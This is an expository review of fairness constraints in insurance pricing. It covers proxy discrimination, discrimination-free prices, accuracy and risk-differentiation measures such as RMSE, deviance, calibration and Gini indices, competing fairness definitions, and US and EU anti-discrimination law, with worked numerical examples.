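# Do fairness constraints cost predictive accuracy and risk differentiation? Evidence from insurance pricing and machine learning

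## How insurers set prices by risk

Insurers have to set each customer's price before they know what that customer's claims will cost. They predict the cost by finding which characteristics went with high or low claims on past policies, and they charge new customers accordingly. Laws and social norms put some characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, off limits. A fairness constraint here is a rule of this kind that a whole set of prices must satisfy. Because it restricts how a pricing model can use the data, it can reduce the accuracy of the predictions and make it harder to tell high risks from low ones. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, and machine-learning researchers have both tried to work out how large these effects are.

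### From claims to a price

Insurers start with the *pure premium*, the expected claim cost of a policy before they add expenses and profit. It equals claim frequency (the expected number of claims per year of cover) multiplied by claim severity (the average cost of a claim). A driver who makes one claim every ten years on average, at $3,000 a claim, has a pure premium of $300 a year. That driver's claims cost nothing in most years and several thousand dollars in a few. The $300 is an average over many similar drivers, so insurers need a lot of data to estimate it.

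Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, a handbook for practising actuaries, recommend modelling claim frequency and severity separately where the data allow. A characteristic may go with more claims but smaller ones, and a single model of total cost would then show no effect. Claim sizes also vary so much that a model of total cost can miss a real effect on frequency.

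The standard tool for both jobs is the generalized linear model, or GLM. In the form that insurers mostly use, it looks like this:

ln(μ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Here μ is the prediction, say the average cost of a claim. The x's are the rating factors, the characteristics that set the price, such as the age of the car or the driver's claims history. The b's are coefficients, which software calculates to fit past data as well as possible. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so the prediction is a base amount times one multiplier for each characteristic.

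Goldburd and colleagues give a small invented example for the severity of car claims, with two rating factors: the driver's age in years, and marital status (1 for married, 0 for unmarried). The coefficients are 5.8 for the base, 0.1 for each year of age and −0.15 for marriage. For a married driver aged 25 the model then gives:

$330.30 × 12.182 × 0.861 ≈ $3,464

The first number is the base, the second is the factor for age 25, and the third is a discount of about 14% for being married. If a separate frequency model predicts 0.1 claims a year for the same driver, the pure premium is about $346. Multiplying is more practical than adding because the price can never fall below zero, and a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes more sense than a flat $500 on every policy, large or small.

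The weakness of a GLM is its rigidity. In the example, each extra year of age raises the cost of a claim by about 10.5%, whatever the driver's age. In real car insurance, the pure premium is highest for teenagers, falls through the twenties and thirties, and rises again in old age. An actuary has to notice this curve and build it into the formula by hand. The actuary also has to add interactions by hand, where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as when a powerful engine matters more with a young driver.

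Boosted trees pick up such patterns without anyone specifying them. A decision tree sorts policyholders by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the driver under 26? is the car over ten years old?) and predicts an average for the people at the end of each branch. Boosting adds together many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier trees. XGBoost, short for Extreme Gradient Boosting, is a popular program for this. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) found that boosting consistently outperformed the GLM, single trees and another tree-based method on a real insurance portfolio.

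Insurers still use GLMs, partly because a table of factors is easy to program and to explain to the agents who sell the policies. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025) build their rating plans around GLMs in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*. The choice of model also matters for fairness. Using French car insurance data, Huang and Xin report in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that XGBoost can be more sensitive than a GLM to small differences between groups.

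### Leaving the protected attribute out

This research uses Y for the claim cost of a policy, X for all its rating factors together, and D for the protected attribute, the characteristic that should not influence the price under law or social norms. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) treats the division between X and D as a social decision that no statistical test can make. It then defines two prices.

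The *best-estimate price* is E[Y | X, D], the expected claim cost Y given everything known about the customer, including the protected attribute D. It has the smallest average squared error of any price calculated from the same information. The *unawareness price* is E[Y | X], the expected claim cost given the rating factors X alone. An insurer gets it by deleting D from the data and refitting the model.

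Deleting D does less than one might think. Antonio (2022), in *Bias, fairness and discrimination-free insurance pricing*, shows this with a fictional car portfolio of 1,172 years of cover and 204 claims, in which sex is the protected attribute and car size the only rating factor. If every claim costs €1,000, the yearly pure premiums are:

| | Small car | Large car |
|---|---|---|
| Women, best-estimate price | €146 | €169 |
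| Men, best-estimate price | €175 | €237 |
| Everyone, unawareness price | €156 | €220 |

Men account for 75% of the cover on large cars but only 32% on small ones. The unawareness price for a large car is therefore mostly a man's price: 0.25 × €169 + 0.75 × €237 = €220. In general terms,

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, D = d] × P(D = d | X),

where the sum runs over the protected groups d. The last term is the probability that a customer belongs to group d, given the rating factors. Nobody told the model the driver's sex, yet the price depends on a guess about it. A large car adds roughly 15% to the cost of insuring a woman and roughly 35% to the cost of insuring a man, but it adds over 40% to the unawareness price. The excess is there because a large car is a sign of a male driver, an effect known as *proxy discrimination*.

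The unawareness price also creates a *cross-subsidy*, in which one group pays more than its expected cost so that another can pay less. A woman with a large car pays €51 more than her expected cost, and a man with a small car pays €19 less than his. Over the whole portfolio, women pay about €106,000 for claims that cost €97,000, and men pay about €98,000 for claims that cost €107,000.

If D has no bearing on claims once the rating factors are known, the two prices coincide, as Lindholm and colleagues point out, and deleting D does not reduce predictive accuracy. If D does carry extra information, an insurer forbidden to use it must determine whether it may still use the rating factors correlated with D. Chalk and colleagues list this among the practical problems of building a rating plan.

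### Why insurers charge different prices

To stay solvent, an insurer must collect enough in premiums to cover its total claims, but that alone does not require prices to follow risk. In Antonio's portfolio, the best-estimate prices and the unawareness prices both bring in €204,000, exactly the expected cost of the claims. A flat price of €174 for everybody would bring in the same amount. As long as the same people keep buying, all three sets of prices are equally good for solvency.

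Customers can leave if a competitor charges them less. Suppose the insurer charges the flat €174 and a competitor offers women with small cars a policy at €160, still €14 above what they cost. If they all leave, the insurer is left with 121 claims over 605 years of cover and must raise its price to €200. Women with large cars and men with small ones now pay well above their cost too. If they also leave, only men with large cars remain, at €237. In this process, called *adverse selection*, low-risk customers leave and high-risk customers stay or join because prices do not reflect risk. Its extreme form is called a "death spiral".

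How seriously adverse selection threatens insurance markets is disputed. *Better Together?* (2021) notes that it has been less of a problem in practice than theory suggests. One reason is that people who dislike risk will buy cover even when it is somewhat overpriced for them. Many also renew out of habit. Rough risk classes may therefore be enough to keep an insurance pool viable, and adverse selection alone does not justify ever finer ones. The case for finer classes is weaker still when a rule binds every insurer, because no competitor may then offer women a lower price based on their sex. Customers can still look for an insurer that charges them less based on other factors, or go without cover where the law permits it.

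A second reason to let insurers differentiate is that separate prices give people an incentive to reduce their risk, according to *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, 2014). For example, a driver who pays more after an accident has a reason to take care. This argument is weak for protected attributes such as sex and ethnicity, because hardly anyone can change them in response to a premium.

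### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Insurers have commercial reasons to price by risk, but people disagree about what a fair price is. Under *actuarial fairness*, each person pays their own expected cost, whereas *solidarity* means that people share costs even when their risks differ. Actuarial fairness is usually traced to a 1963 article by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

All insurance involves some form of solidarity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes chance solidarity from subsidizing solidarity. In chance solidarity, people with equal risks pay the same premium, and those who have no accident pay for those who do. This is compatible with actuarial fairness. The dispute is only over subsidizing solidarity, in which people at low risk pay for people at high risk, or the better-off pay for the poor.

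The best argument for taking it is that actuarially fair prices charge high-risk customers more whether or not the risk is their fault. Someone with an inherited disease, for example, has to live with the illness and also pay a higher premium because of it. Where cover is a necessity, some people may also be unable to afford it.

Defenders of risk-based prices have usually appealed to efficiency, or to the principle that people should bear their own costs. *Premium Justice* (Pantin, 2025, *University of Chicago Business Law Review*) defends them on egalitarian grounds instead. It argues that we should look at the benefit each person gets from being insured, meaning the most they would have paid for the policy minus what they did pay.

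Suppose Charles and David are buying health insurance. Charles expects costs of $5,000 and would pay up to $6,250 to avoid the uncertainty. David expects $3,500 and would pay up to $4,375. At a flat price of $4,250, both buy, but Charles gains $2,000 and David only $125. If each pays his expected cost, Charles gains $1,250 and David $875. The total gain is $2,125 either way, but risk-based pricing divides it more equally. Pantin argues that neither has a better claim to the gain, since insurance works only if people join together.

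The argument holds only if high-risk people value cover more than low-risk people do, which will often be true. If Charles and David would instead both pay at most $5,500, the flat price gives each of them a gain of $1,250, and risk-based prices divide the gain unequally. The more serious objection is that the calculation starts when people buy insurance and leaves out that Charles was already worse off. Pantin accepts this limit, and would have the state help people like Charles through taxes and transfers rather than through premiums. How satisfactory that answer is depends on whether the state actually provides the help. Charging people more because of their race or sex can also insult them, and transfers do not undo the insult.

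*Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* takes an intermediate position. It rejects the main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust, but also finds that the usual defences of risk classification would give insurers more freedom than most other businesses have. It defends a more limited right to classify.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, let a regulator choose a point between the actuarially fair premium, E[Y | X, D], and the solidarity premium, E[Y | X], by setting a number α. Among customers with the same rating factors, the lowest premium must be at least a fraction α of the highest. For large cars in Antonio's portfolio, the best-estimate prices are €169 and €237, a ratio of 0.71, so a rule of α = 0.9 would force them closer together. Each set of customers with the same rating factors must still cover its own expected claims, which limits solidarity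 because drivers of small cars never help to pay for large ones. At α = 1, customers pay the unawareness price, which still contains the proxy effect.

Who subsidizes whom after a fairness correction is not always obvious. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) examined price changes by age and sex in two motor insurance datasets. In one, young low-risk women subsidized both older, riskier women and low-risk men. In the other, subsidies went mainly from younger to older customers of the same sex.

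*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an insurer's price list as the result of three decisions: how to sort customers into classes, what average price to set within each class, and how much money to shift between classes. Pooling unequal risks moves premiums away from individual expected costs even before a fairness rule applies, and such a rule can move them further.

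## How lost accuracy and lost risk differentiation are measured

To test a fairness rule, researchers usually fit one pricing model without the rule and one with it, then compare the models' accuracy and risk differentiation on policies not used in the fitting. Accuracy is how close the prices come to the cost of claims, and risk differentiation is how well the prices separate high risks from low ones. Both are hard to measure because nobody observes a policyholder's expected cost. The data contain only actual claims, and most policies have none.

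### Squared error and claim noise

The most familiar measure of accuracy is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − πᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ is the claim cost of policy i, πᵢ is its price (the pure premium) and n is the number of policies. The result is an amount of money. Squaring the errors makes large ones count for much more than small ones.

Most of this error has nothing to do with the pricing rule. To see why, write μ for the best-estimate price E[Y | X, D], and π for any other price calculated from the same information. The error of π then has two parts:

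Y − π = (Y − μ) + (μ − π)

Squaring this and averaging over all policyholders gives

E[(Y − π)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2E[(Y − μ)(μ − π)] + E[(μ − π)²].

The middle term is zero. Among customers with the same X and D, the gap μ − π is a fixed number, while Y − μ averages out to zero because μ is the average claim cost of exactly those customers. That leaves

E[(Y − π)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + E[(μ − π)²].

The first term is claim noise, the error that remains even at the best-estimate price because accidents depend partly on chance. The second is the *excess error*, the average squared gap between the price charged and the best-estimate price. A fairness rule can change only the second term.

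Suppose half of an insurer's policyholders have a 5% chance of a 2,000 claim and the other half have a 15% chance. The right prices are the expected claims, 100 and 300. The variance of claims is 2,000² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 190,000 for the low-risk half and 2,000² × 0.15 × 0.85 = 510,000 for the high-risk half, which averages 350,000. The RMSE of the right prices is the square root of this average, about 592.

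Now the insurer charges everyone 200. Every price is wrong by 100, which adds 100² = 10,000 to the mean squared error, bringing it to 360,000 and the RMSE to 600. RMSE has risen by only 1.4%, even though the insurer no longer differentiates by risk and low-risk customers pay twice what they cost.

The percentage increase in RMSE also depends on how large and rare the claims are. If claims are ten times larger and ten times rarer, the two halves have a 0.5% and a 1.5% chance of a 20,000 claim. The right prices are still 100 and 300, and a flat price of 200 is still off by 100 for each half, but RMSE now rises by only 0.13%. A small percentage increase in RMSE is therefore very weak evidence that a rule has little effect on how well prices match risk.

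The square root of the excess error is more informative. In both versions it is 100, or half the average premium. A reader can estimate it from two published RMSE figures by taking the square root of the difference between their squares, here √(600² − 592²) ≈ 100. This works as long as the model without the rule comes close to the best-estimate price and the figures are not rounded too much.

Small gaps are hard to detect this way. If the insurer charged 110 and 290 instead of 100 and 300, the excess error would be 100. In a test on 10,000 policies, the difference between the two mean squared errors would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 118, so the worse prices could easily have the lower error.

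### Deviance

Squared error treats a gap of 100 the same whether the right price is 100 or 1,000, and a handful of very large claims can dominate it. *Deviance* is a family of error measures that suit claims data better. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* uses one version for the number of claims and another for their size, because most policyholders in its data had no claims and a few had enormous ones. The version for claim numbers, called Poisson deviance, is

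D = 2 Σ [yᵢ ln(yᵢ/mᵢ) − (yᵢ − mᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the number of claims on policy i and mᵢ is the predicted number. The logarithmic term counts as zero for a policy without claims. The version for claim sizes, gamma deviance, depends only on the ratio of the actual claim to the prediction, so being 10% out counts the same for a small claim as for a large one.

In the two-class example, replacing the correct claim frequencies (5% and 15%) with a flat 10% raises the average Poisson deviance from 0.434 to 0.461, or 6%. The same change raises RMSE by 1.4%. The low-risk class, whose predicted frequency is double the true one, accounts for 59% of the increase in deviance but only half of the increase in squared error.

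Noise is also a problem with deviance. In *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, Wüthrich (2026) proves that the split into noise and gap holds for a class of error measures that includes squared error and the deviances. The ranking of two price lists can also change with the measure, so researchers should choose a measure before they see the results.

Some error measures are unsuitable altogether. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, require that the expected error be lowest when the prediction equals the expected cost. Mean absolute error, the average size of the unsquared errors, does not meet this requirement. In the two-class example, mean absolute error is 350 when the insurer charges the right prices but only 200 when it charges everybody nothing.

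### Calibration

A set of prices is *calibrated* if people charged a given pure premium cost that amount on average:

E[Y | π = p] = p for every price p.

*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) explains that under full calibration, each group of customers paying the same premium covers its own claims. Actuaries also call this autocalibration. It is stricter than requiring total premiums to match total claims, which an insurer can achieve by multiplying every price by the same factor. *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models* (Israni, Daly and colleagues, 2026) rescales all its models in this way before comparing them, so that a wrong overall price level does not distort the results.

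A calibration check can detect prices that are too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other, but not a lack of differentiation. The flat price of 200 is perfectly calibrated, since the people who pay it cost 200 on average. Calibration also doesn't rule out cross-subsidies between people who pay the same price. For example, the unawareness price for large cars in Antonio's portfolio is calibrated but overcharges women. Checking calibration separately for women and men would reveal this.

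Policies that last less than a year complicate the calibration check. Wüthrich constructs an example with yearly prices between 800 and 1,200 that is perfectly calibrated if every policy counts equally. If each policy instead counts in proportion to its length, prices below 1,000 are about 42 too low and those above 1,000 about 25 too high. Weighting by length is right for an insurer because it matches the money that comes in and goes out.

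### Ranking and spread

Risk differentiation requires ranking customers correctly by risk and setting their prices far enough apart. Insurance studies often report only the *normalized Gini index*, which measures the ranking.

To calculate it, sort the policyholders from the highest price to the lowest and plot the share of total claim costs that comes from the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. If the prices carry no information about risk, the curve is a straight diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. The better the ranking, the further the curve rises above the diagonal. The index compares that rise with the rise for a perfect ordering by actual claims:

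normalized Gini = (area for the prices − 0.5) / (area for a perfect ordering − 0.5)

Suppose three equally large groups of customers have a 5%, 10% and 15% chance of a 2,000 claim, so the right prices are 100, 200 and 300. The most expensive third of customers accounts for half of all claim costs, and the most expensive two-thirds for five-sixths. The area under the curve of these cumulative shares is 0.611. A perfect ordering would put the 10% of customers who have a claim first, for an area of 0.95, and a random ordering would give 0.5. The index is therefore (0.611 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.25. Even exactly right prices score far below 1, because a score of 1 would require knowing in advance who will have a claim.

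If the insurer instead charges the three groups 180, 200 and 220, the order of the prices stays the same, so the curve does not change and the index is still 0.25. But the lowest-risk group now pays 80% more than it costs, and the highest-risk group pays 27% less. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, explains that the index depends only on the rank of each price, not its amount.

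A different Gini index, the one economists use for income inequality, measures the spread of prices. It is the average absolute difference between the prices of two randomly chosen customers, divided by twice the average price. The table compares four price lists for the three groups.

| Prices for low, middle and high risk | RMSE | Root of excess error | Normalized Gini | Gini of the prices themselves | Calibrated? |
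|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | 594 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | yes |
| 180, 200, 220 | 598 | 65 | 0.25 | 0.04 | no |
| 100, 300, 200 | 600 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.22 | no |
| 200, 200, 200 | 600 | 82 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The last two lists have the same RMSE, although one charges everybody the same and the other has plenty of spread but puts two groups in the wrong order. Delong and Wüthrich use a decomposition that separates such cases:

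E[(Y − π)²] = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | π]) + E[(E[Y | π] − π)²]

Var(Y) is the total variance of claim costs. The second term measures how much average costs differ between people who pay different prices, and the third measures how miscalibrated the prices are. The excess error comes entirely from a smaller second term for the flat price, and entirely from the third term for the price lists (180, 200, 220) and (100, 300, 200).

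This matters because an insurer can repair poor calibration without new information, by charging each price group what it actually costs. That repair cannot separate customers who are now charged the same price. If a fairness rule narrowed the price differences, the repair may also break the rule.

The normalized Gini index is safer for comparing price lists when all of them are calibrated. Wüthrich's 2022 paper proves that, among calibrated prices based on the same information, the true expected costs have the highest index. Without calibration, the model with the highest index can be the wrong one. Delong and Wüthrich add that the index and squared error can rank even two calibrated price lists in opposite orders. They trace this to an implicit weighting in the index that changes with the price list, so each list is evaluated slightly differently.

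Published figures also come from different versions of the index. *Predictive Claim Scores for Dynamic Multi-Product Risk Classification in Insurance* (2019) distinguishes a simple version, which compares a model with a flat premium, from a ratio version, which compares it with an existing price list. *Boosting insights* uses the ratio version. Boosted trees scored 6.57 out of 100 with the GLM as the existing list, and the GLM scored 3.93 with boosted trees as the existing list, so each model identified some customers that the other mispriced. Neither score is comparable with the 0.25 above.

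Small differences in the index may also be due to chance. In *A Posteriori Risk Classification and Ratemaking with Random Effects* (2022), the standard errors were too large to tell whether any of the candidate insurance models differed in performance. If a fairness rule changes the index by less than such a margin, the ranking may still have become worse.

### Lift and the double lift chart

*Lift* is the difference in risk between the top and the bottom of a price list. *Dynamic online prediction model and its application to automobile claim frequency data* (2023) expresses it as the average outcome for the tenth of policyholders with the highest predictions, divided by the average for the tenth with the lowest. A ratio of claims depends on how policyholders are ranked, while a ratio of prices depends on how far apart the prices are. If the three groups pay 180, 200 and 220, the most expensive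 group still has three times the claims of the cheapest, but pays only 1.22 times as much.

A lift chart shows both lost accuracy and lost risk differentiation. The actuary sorts policies by price, divides them into groups with equal amounts of cover, and plots each group's average price and average claim cost. Where the two lines separate, the prices are poorly calibrated. If every policy has the same price, both lines are flat because the price does not differentiate between risks.

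The *double lift chart* compares two price lists directly, and *Improving Business Insurance Loss Models by Leveraging InsurTech Innovation* (2024) describes it as common in insurance companies. The actuary divides each customer's price under one list by the price under the other, sorts the customers by this ratio, and forms groups with equal amounts of cover. For each group, the chart shows the average claim cost and the average price under both lists. In the two-class example, the low-risk customers would be at one end of the chart, with claims of 100, a best-estimate price of 100 and a flat price of 200. The high-risk customers would be at the other end, with claims of 300, a best-estimate price of 300 and the same flat price of 200.

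The chart suits fairness corrections because it puts the customers whose prices change most at the two ends. It can also show that neither list is right. In *Boosting insights*, boosted trees were more accurate than the GLM in the two outermost of five groups and less accurate in the middle three. A related chart in the same study compares claims with the GLM premiums, and there the boosted trees overcorrected. For the customers with the largest discounts, the boosted-tree premiums averaged 22% below the GLM premiums, but claims were only 16% below them.

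The double lift chart cannot detect an error that both price lists share, and it can miss over- and undercharging that cancel out within a group. Israni and colleagues instead calculate a ratio for each policyholder, dividing the unawareness price by the best-estimate price. A ratio of 1.2 means the policyholder pays 20% more than the model's best estimate of their cost. The ratio shows individual overcharges that a group average can hide, but its accuracy depends entirely on the accuracy of the best estimate.

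### Why classification accuracy does not suit prices

Most machine-learning research on fairness concerns yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, as Denuit et al. and Israni et al. point out. The usual measure is *classification accuracy*, the share of cases the model predicts correctly. It can suit an insurer's decision to accept or refuse a customer, but it works badly for prices.

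In the two-class example, nobody has more than a 15% chance of a claim, so the most accurate prediction for every customer is "no claim", which is right 90% of the time. An insurer that knows who has a 5% risk and who has a 15% risk makes the same predictions as one that treats everyone alike, so losing all risk differentiation does not reduce classification accuracy.

Classification uses a cutoff. If the cutoff is 50%, raising someone's estimated risk from 5% to 15% doesn't change the prediction, but raising it from 49% to 51% reverses it. In pricing, the first change triples the premium and the second increases it by 4%. Any pricing error makes somebody overpay or underpay, whatever their level of risk.

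Some classification studies instead report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. AUC doesn't require a cutoff. For yes-or-no outcomes, it gives the same information as the normalized Gini index, so it also doesn't measure the size of price differences.

### What a claim of small cost has to report

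If a study finds that a fairness rule reduces accuracy only slightly, it should report the square root of the excess mean squared error, in currency units, alongside the average premium. Where claims vary widely in size, it should also report the change in deviance. It should include a measure of ranking with its margin of error, and compare prices with claims from the cheapest customers to the most expensive to show any lost spread in prices. An unchanged Gini index or a 1% rise in RMSE is not enough evidence, because either can occur while an insurer charges some customers nearly double what they cost.

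Researchers also need to state what they compare the fair prices with. Nobody knows the true best-estimate price, so they use the predictions of an unrestricted model. They can calculate the average squared gap between the two sets of prices without using claims, which avoids most of the noise. But if some of the risk differences in the unrestricted model are due to chance, part of the gap may be an improvement, and the fair prices may even predict new claims better. Researchers therefore need to report the gap alongside both models' errors on new policies.

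## Competing definitions of a fair premium, and what the law requires

How much a fairness rule reduces accuracy depends on what the rule requires. Some rules restrict the information an insurer may use. Others involve comparing the prices or claims of protected groups, whatever information the insurer used to set the prices. Legislators rarely state their rule as a formula, so regulators and researchers have to translate legal wording into something they can calculate.

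### A postcode that predicts both theft and ethnicity

Suppose an insurer covers cars against theft in two postcodes, North and South, with the same number of customers in each. Each theft costs the insurer €10,000. The protected attribute D is ethnicity, with two groups of equal size, A and B. Four-fifths of group A live in North, and four-fifths of group B live in South. Postcode is the only rating factor.

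In the simple case, thieves steal 1% of cars a year in North and 2% in South, whoever owns them. In the garage case, group B loses more cars in both postcodes because fewer of its members have a garage, and the insurer does not record who has one.

| Expected yearly cost | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case, both groups | €100 | €200 |
| Garage case, group A | €100 | €200 |
| Garage case, group B | €120 | €240 |

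*Unawareness* requires the price π to depend only on the rating factors X. In the simple case, the insurer charges €100 and €200. In the garage case, the unawareness price is €104 in North (0.8 × €100 + 0.2 × €120) and €232 in South. South is twice as risky as North for either group, but its price is 2.23 times as high. Unawareness permits this excess, which is proxy discrimination.

*Absence of proxy discrimination* requires that the postcode affect the price only through its own link to theft, and not through what it reveals about ethnicity. The *discrimination-free price* achieves this:

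π(X) = Σ E[Y | X, D = d] × w_d

The weights w_d are the same for every customer, whereas the unawareness price uses weights that change with the postcode. With weights of one half, the garage-case prices are €110 and €220, again a ratio of 2. Group B still pays €198 on average and group A €132, because more of group B live where theft is common. The prices average €165 while claims average €168, so the insurer has to raise every price by about 1.8%. It also needs data on ethnicity to calculate these prices.

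*Demographic parity* rules out such a gap. It requires

P(π ≤ m | D = d) = P(π ≤ m) for every amount m and group d.

The weak form requires only that both groups pay the same price on average. In the simple case, group A pays an average of €120 and group B pays €180, so the prices fail both forms. If the insurer can price only by postcode, a flat €150 is the only price that passes.

*Conditional demographic parity* makes the same comparison among people who are alike on a list L of accepted rating factors:

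P(π ≤ m | L, D = d) = P(π ≤ m | L).

The result depends on whether whoever writes the list includes postcode. If they do, every price based on postcode satisfies the criterion, including the €104 and €232 prices that contain a proxy effect. If they don't, the criterion is the same as demographic parity in this example.

*Equalized odds* compares people with the same actual outcome:

P(π ≤ m | Y = y, D = d) = P(π ≤ m | Y = y).

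In the simple case, a third of group A's theft victims live in South, compared with eight-ninths of group B's. Victims in group A therefore paid €133 on average and victims in group B paid €189, so the prices fail the criterion. The criterion is hard to defend for insurance because most customers have no claim in a given year, and the absence of a claim is weak evidence of how much risk they ran.

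*Calibration within groups* requires prices to match average costs in each group:

E[Y | π = p, D = d] = p.

The prices in the simple case are calibrated within groups. In the garage case, people who pay €104 cost the insurer €100 if they belong to group A and €120 if they belong to group B, and no price based on postcode alone can be calibrated within groups. Prices based on ethnicity alone, €120 for everyone in group A and €216 for everyone in group B, are calibrated within groups even though they ignore postcode.

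*Counterfactual fairness* is a causal criterion, which Lindholm and colleagues trace to 2017 work by the computer scientist Matt Kusner and others. It requires that a person's price would have been the same had they belonged to another group:

π(X if D = d) = π(X if D = d′).

Here "X if D = d" means the rating factors that the same person would have had as a member of group d. Suppose landlords in North turn away members of group B. A person's postcode then depends on their ethnicity, so a price based on postcode does not meet the definition. Suppose instead that the insurer advertised to group A in North and to group B in South. Changing a customer's ethnicity would not change their postcode, so the same price meets the definition. Both explanations could produce the same customer records, so the insurer cannot tell from those records alone which is correct.

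| | €100 / €200, simple case | €104 / €232, garage case | €110 / €220, garage case | Flat price, garage case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No proxy discrimination | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Demographic parity | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Conditional parity, postcode accepted | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Equalized odds | fail | fail | fail | pass |
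| Calibration within groups | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Counterfactual fairness | depends on causes | depends on causes | depends on causes | pass |

### A price without discrimination that fails the group criteria

Lindholm and colleagues constructed a model to show how badly the group criteria can fit insurance. The expected claim equals one rating factor, X₁, and so does the price. Another factor, X₂, affects only how widely claims vary around that average:

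Y given X and D ~ Normal(X₁, 1 + X₂²)

Once X₁ and X₂ are known, the protected attribute D adds no information about claims, so the price cannot contain proxy discrimination. X₁, X₂ and D each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so claims can be negative and the amounts are artificial. D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂.

This price fails demographic parity because it is correlated with D. It also fails equalized odds because its distribution depends on D even among people with the same claim. The variance of the price is 0.604 among people whose claim is 0, but 0.520 among those who also have D = 0.

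Lindholm and colleagues also test *predictive parity*, which requires people who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims in every group. The price fails only because the variance of claims differs between groups. Among people charged 0, the variance is about 1.2 if D = 0 and about 4.5 if D = 2. Average claims equal the price in every group, so the price satisfies calibration within groups, which is the more relevant requirement for a pure premium because a pure premium is an average. The difference in variance can matter when insurers add a margin for uncertainty, and Lindholm and colleagues warn that this margin could bring discrimination back into an acceptable price.

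Their strongest argument against demographic parity is that it makes an insurer's right to use a rating factor depend on its mix of customers. Two companies could have the same claims model, but X₁ might have a correlation of 0.1 with D at Company 1 and none at Company 2. Only Company 2 could then price by X₁, although X₁ predicts claims equally well at both. In the postcode example, a competitor with equal numbers of both groups in each postcode could charge €100 and €200, while the original insurer had to charge everyone €150. The original insurer's customers in North could then save €50 by switching.

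Company 1 could charge a price proportional to X₁ − X₂/9, so Lindholm and colleagues' conclusion that it could charge only a flat price is too strong. This price is uncorrelated with D, and with these normal distributions that makes it independent of D. Its correlation with X₁ is 0.994. But it is arguably stranger than a flat price, because Company 1 would be charging people partly according to X₂, which has no effect on their expected claims, just to cancel out the link with D.

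A regulator could avoid the problem by measuring parity on a common reference population instead of each company's own customers. The rule would then allow the same price list at both companies. Unawareness has a similar defect, because its prices depend on who lives where among an insurer's customers. In the garage case, the competitor's unawareness prices would be €110 and €220 instead of €104 and €232.

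### Which differences the law protects

Most US states require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Actuaries usually read this to mean that a price difference is unfair if it does not correspond to a difference in expected cost. In the simple case, charging €100 in North and €200 in South complies, while the flat €150 could be challenged because it treats unequal risks alike. On its own, the standard would also permit the best-estimate price, which charges by ethnicity in the garage case, so many states also ban the use of particular attributes.

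Such a ban writes the unawareness criterion into law and makes no exception for accurate predictions. In September 2026, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed banning the use of marital status in car insurance pricing (Insurance Journal, *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates*, 2026). Insurers would have to drop any discount for married drivers, even if married drivers cost less to insure.

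The European Union's Directive 2004/113/EC banned sex-based differences in insurance premiums but let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck out that exception in its 2011 Test-Achats ruling. Since 21 December 2012, the ban has applied to all new contracts, even where the difference in premiums would reflect a difference in risk.

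Insurers may still vary premiums by other factors. The European Commission's 2012 guidelines on the ruling allow factors correlated with sex if they are genuine risk factors in their own right. Car size would qualify in Antonio's portfolio, even though the unawareness price there exaggerated its effect. Testing whether a factor is genuine does not limit how much it can change the price, and proxy discrimination arises from the size of that change.

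The guidelines also mention waist-to-hip ratio as a factor health insurers may use. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the same ratio means different things for women and men, so an insurer that may not use sex cannot interpret it properly.

Colorado's SB21-169, enacted in 2021, regulates insurers' use of external consumer data, including credit scores, occupation and "locations", and of models built on such data. The protected attributes include ethnicity, sex and disability. Under Section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, unfair discrimination includes using data that correlate with a protected attribute if this leads to a "disproportionately negative outcome" for a group and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses.

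The last condition allows price differences that reflect risk, though the statute gives no formula for "reasonable". In the simple case, group B pays €60 more than group A and costs the insurer €60 more, which looks lawful. In the garage case, group B pays €77 more under the unawareness price and costs the insurer €96 more. A price that contains proxy discrimination would therefore pass a comparison of group averages. The statute also exempts some information, such as medical history in life insurance where it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality, unless a model combines it with external data.

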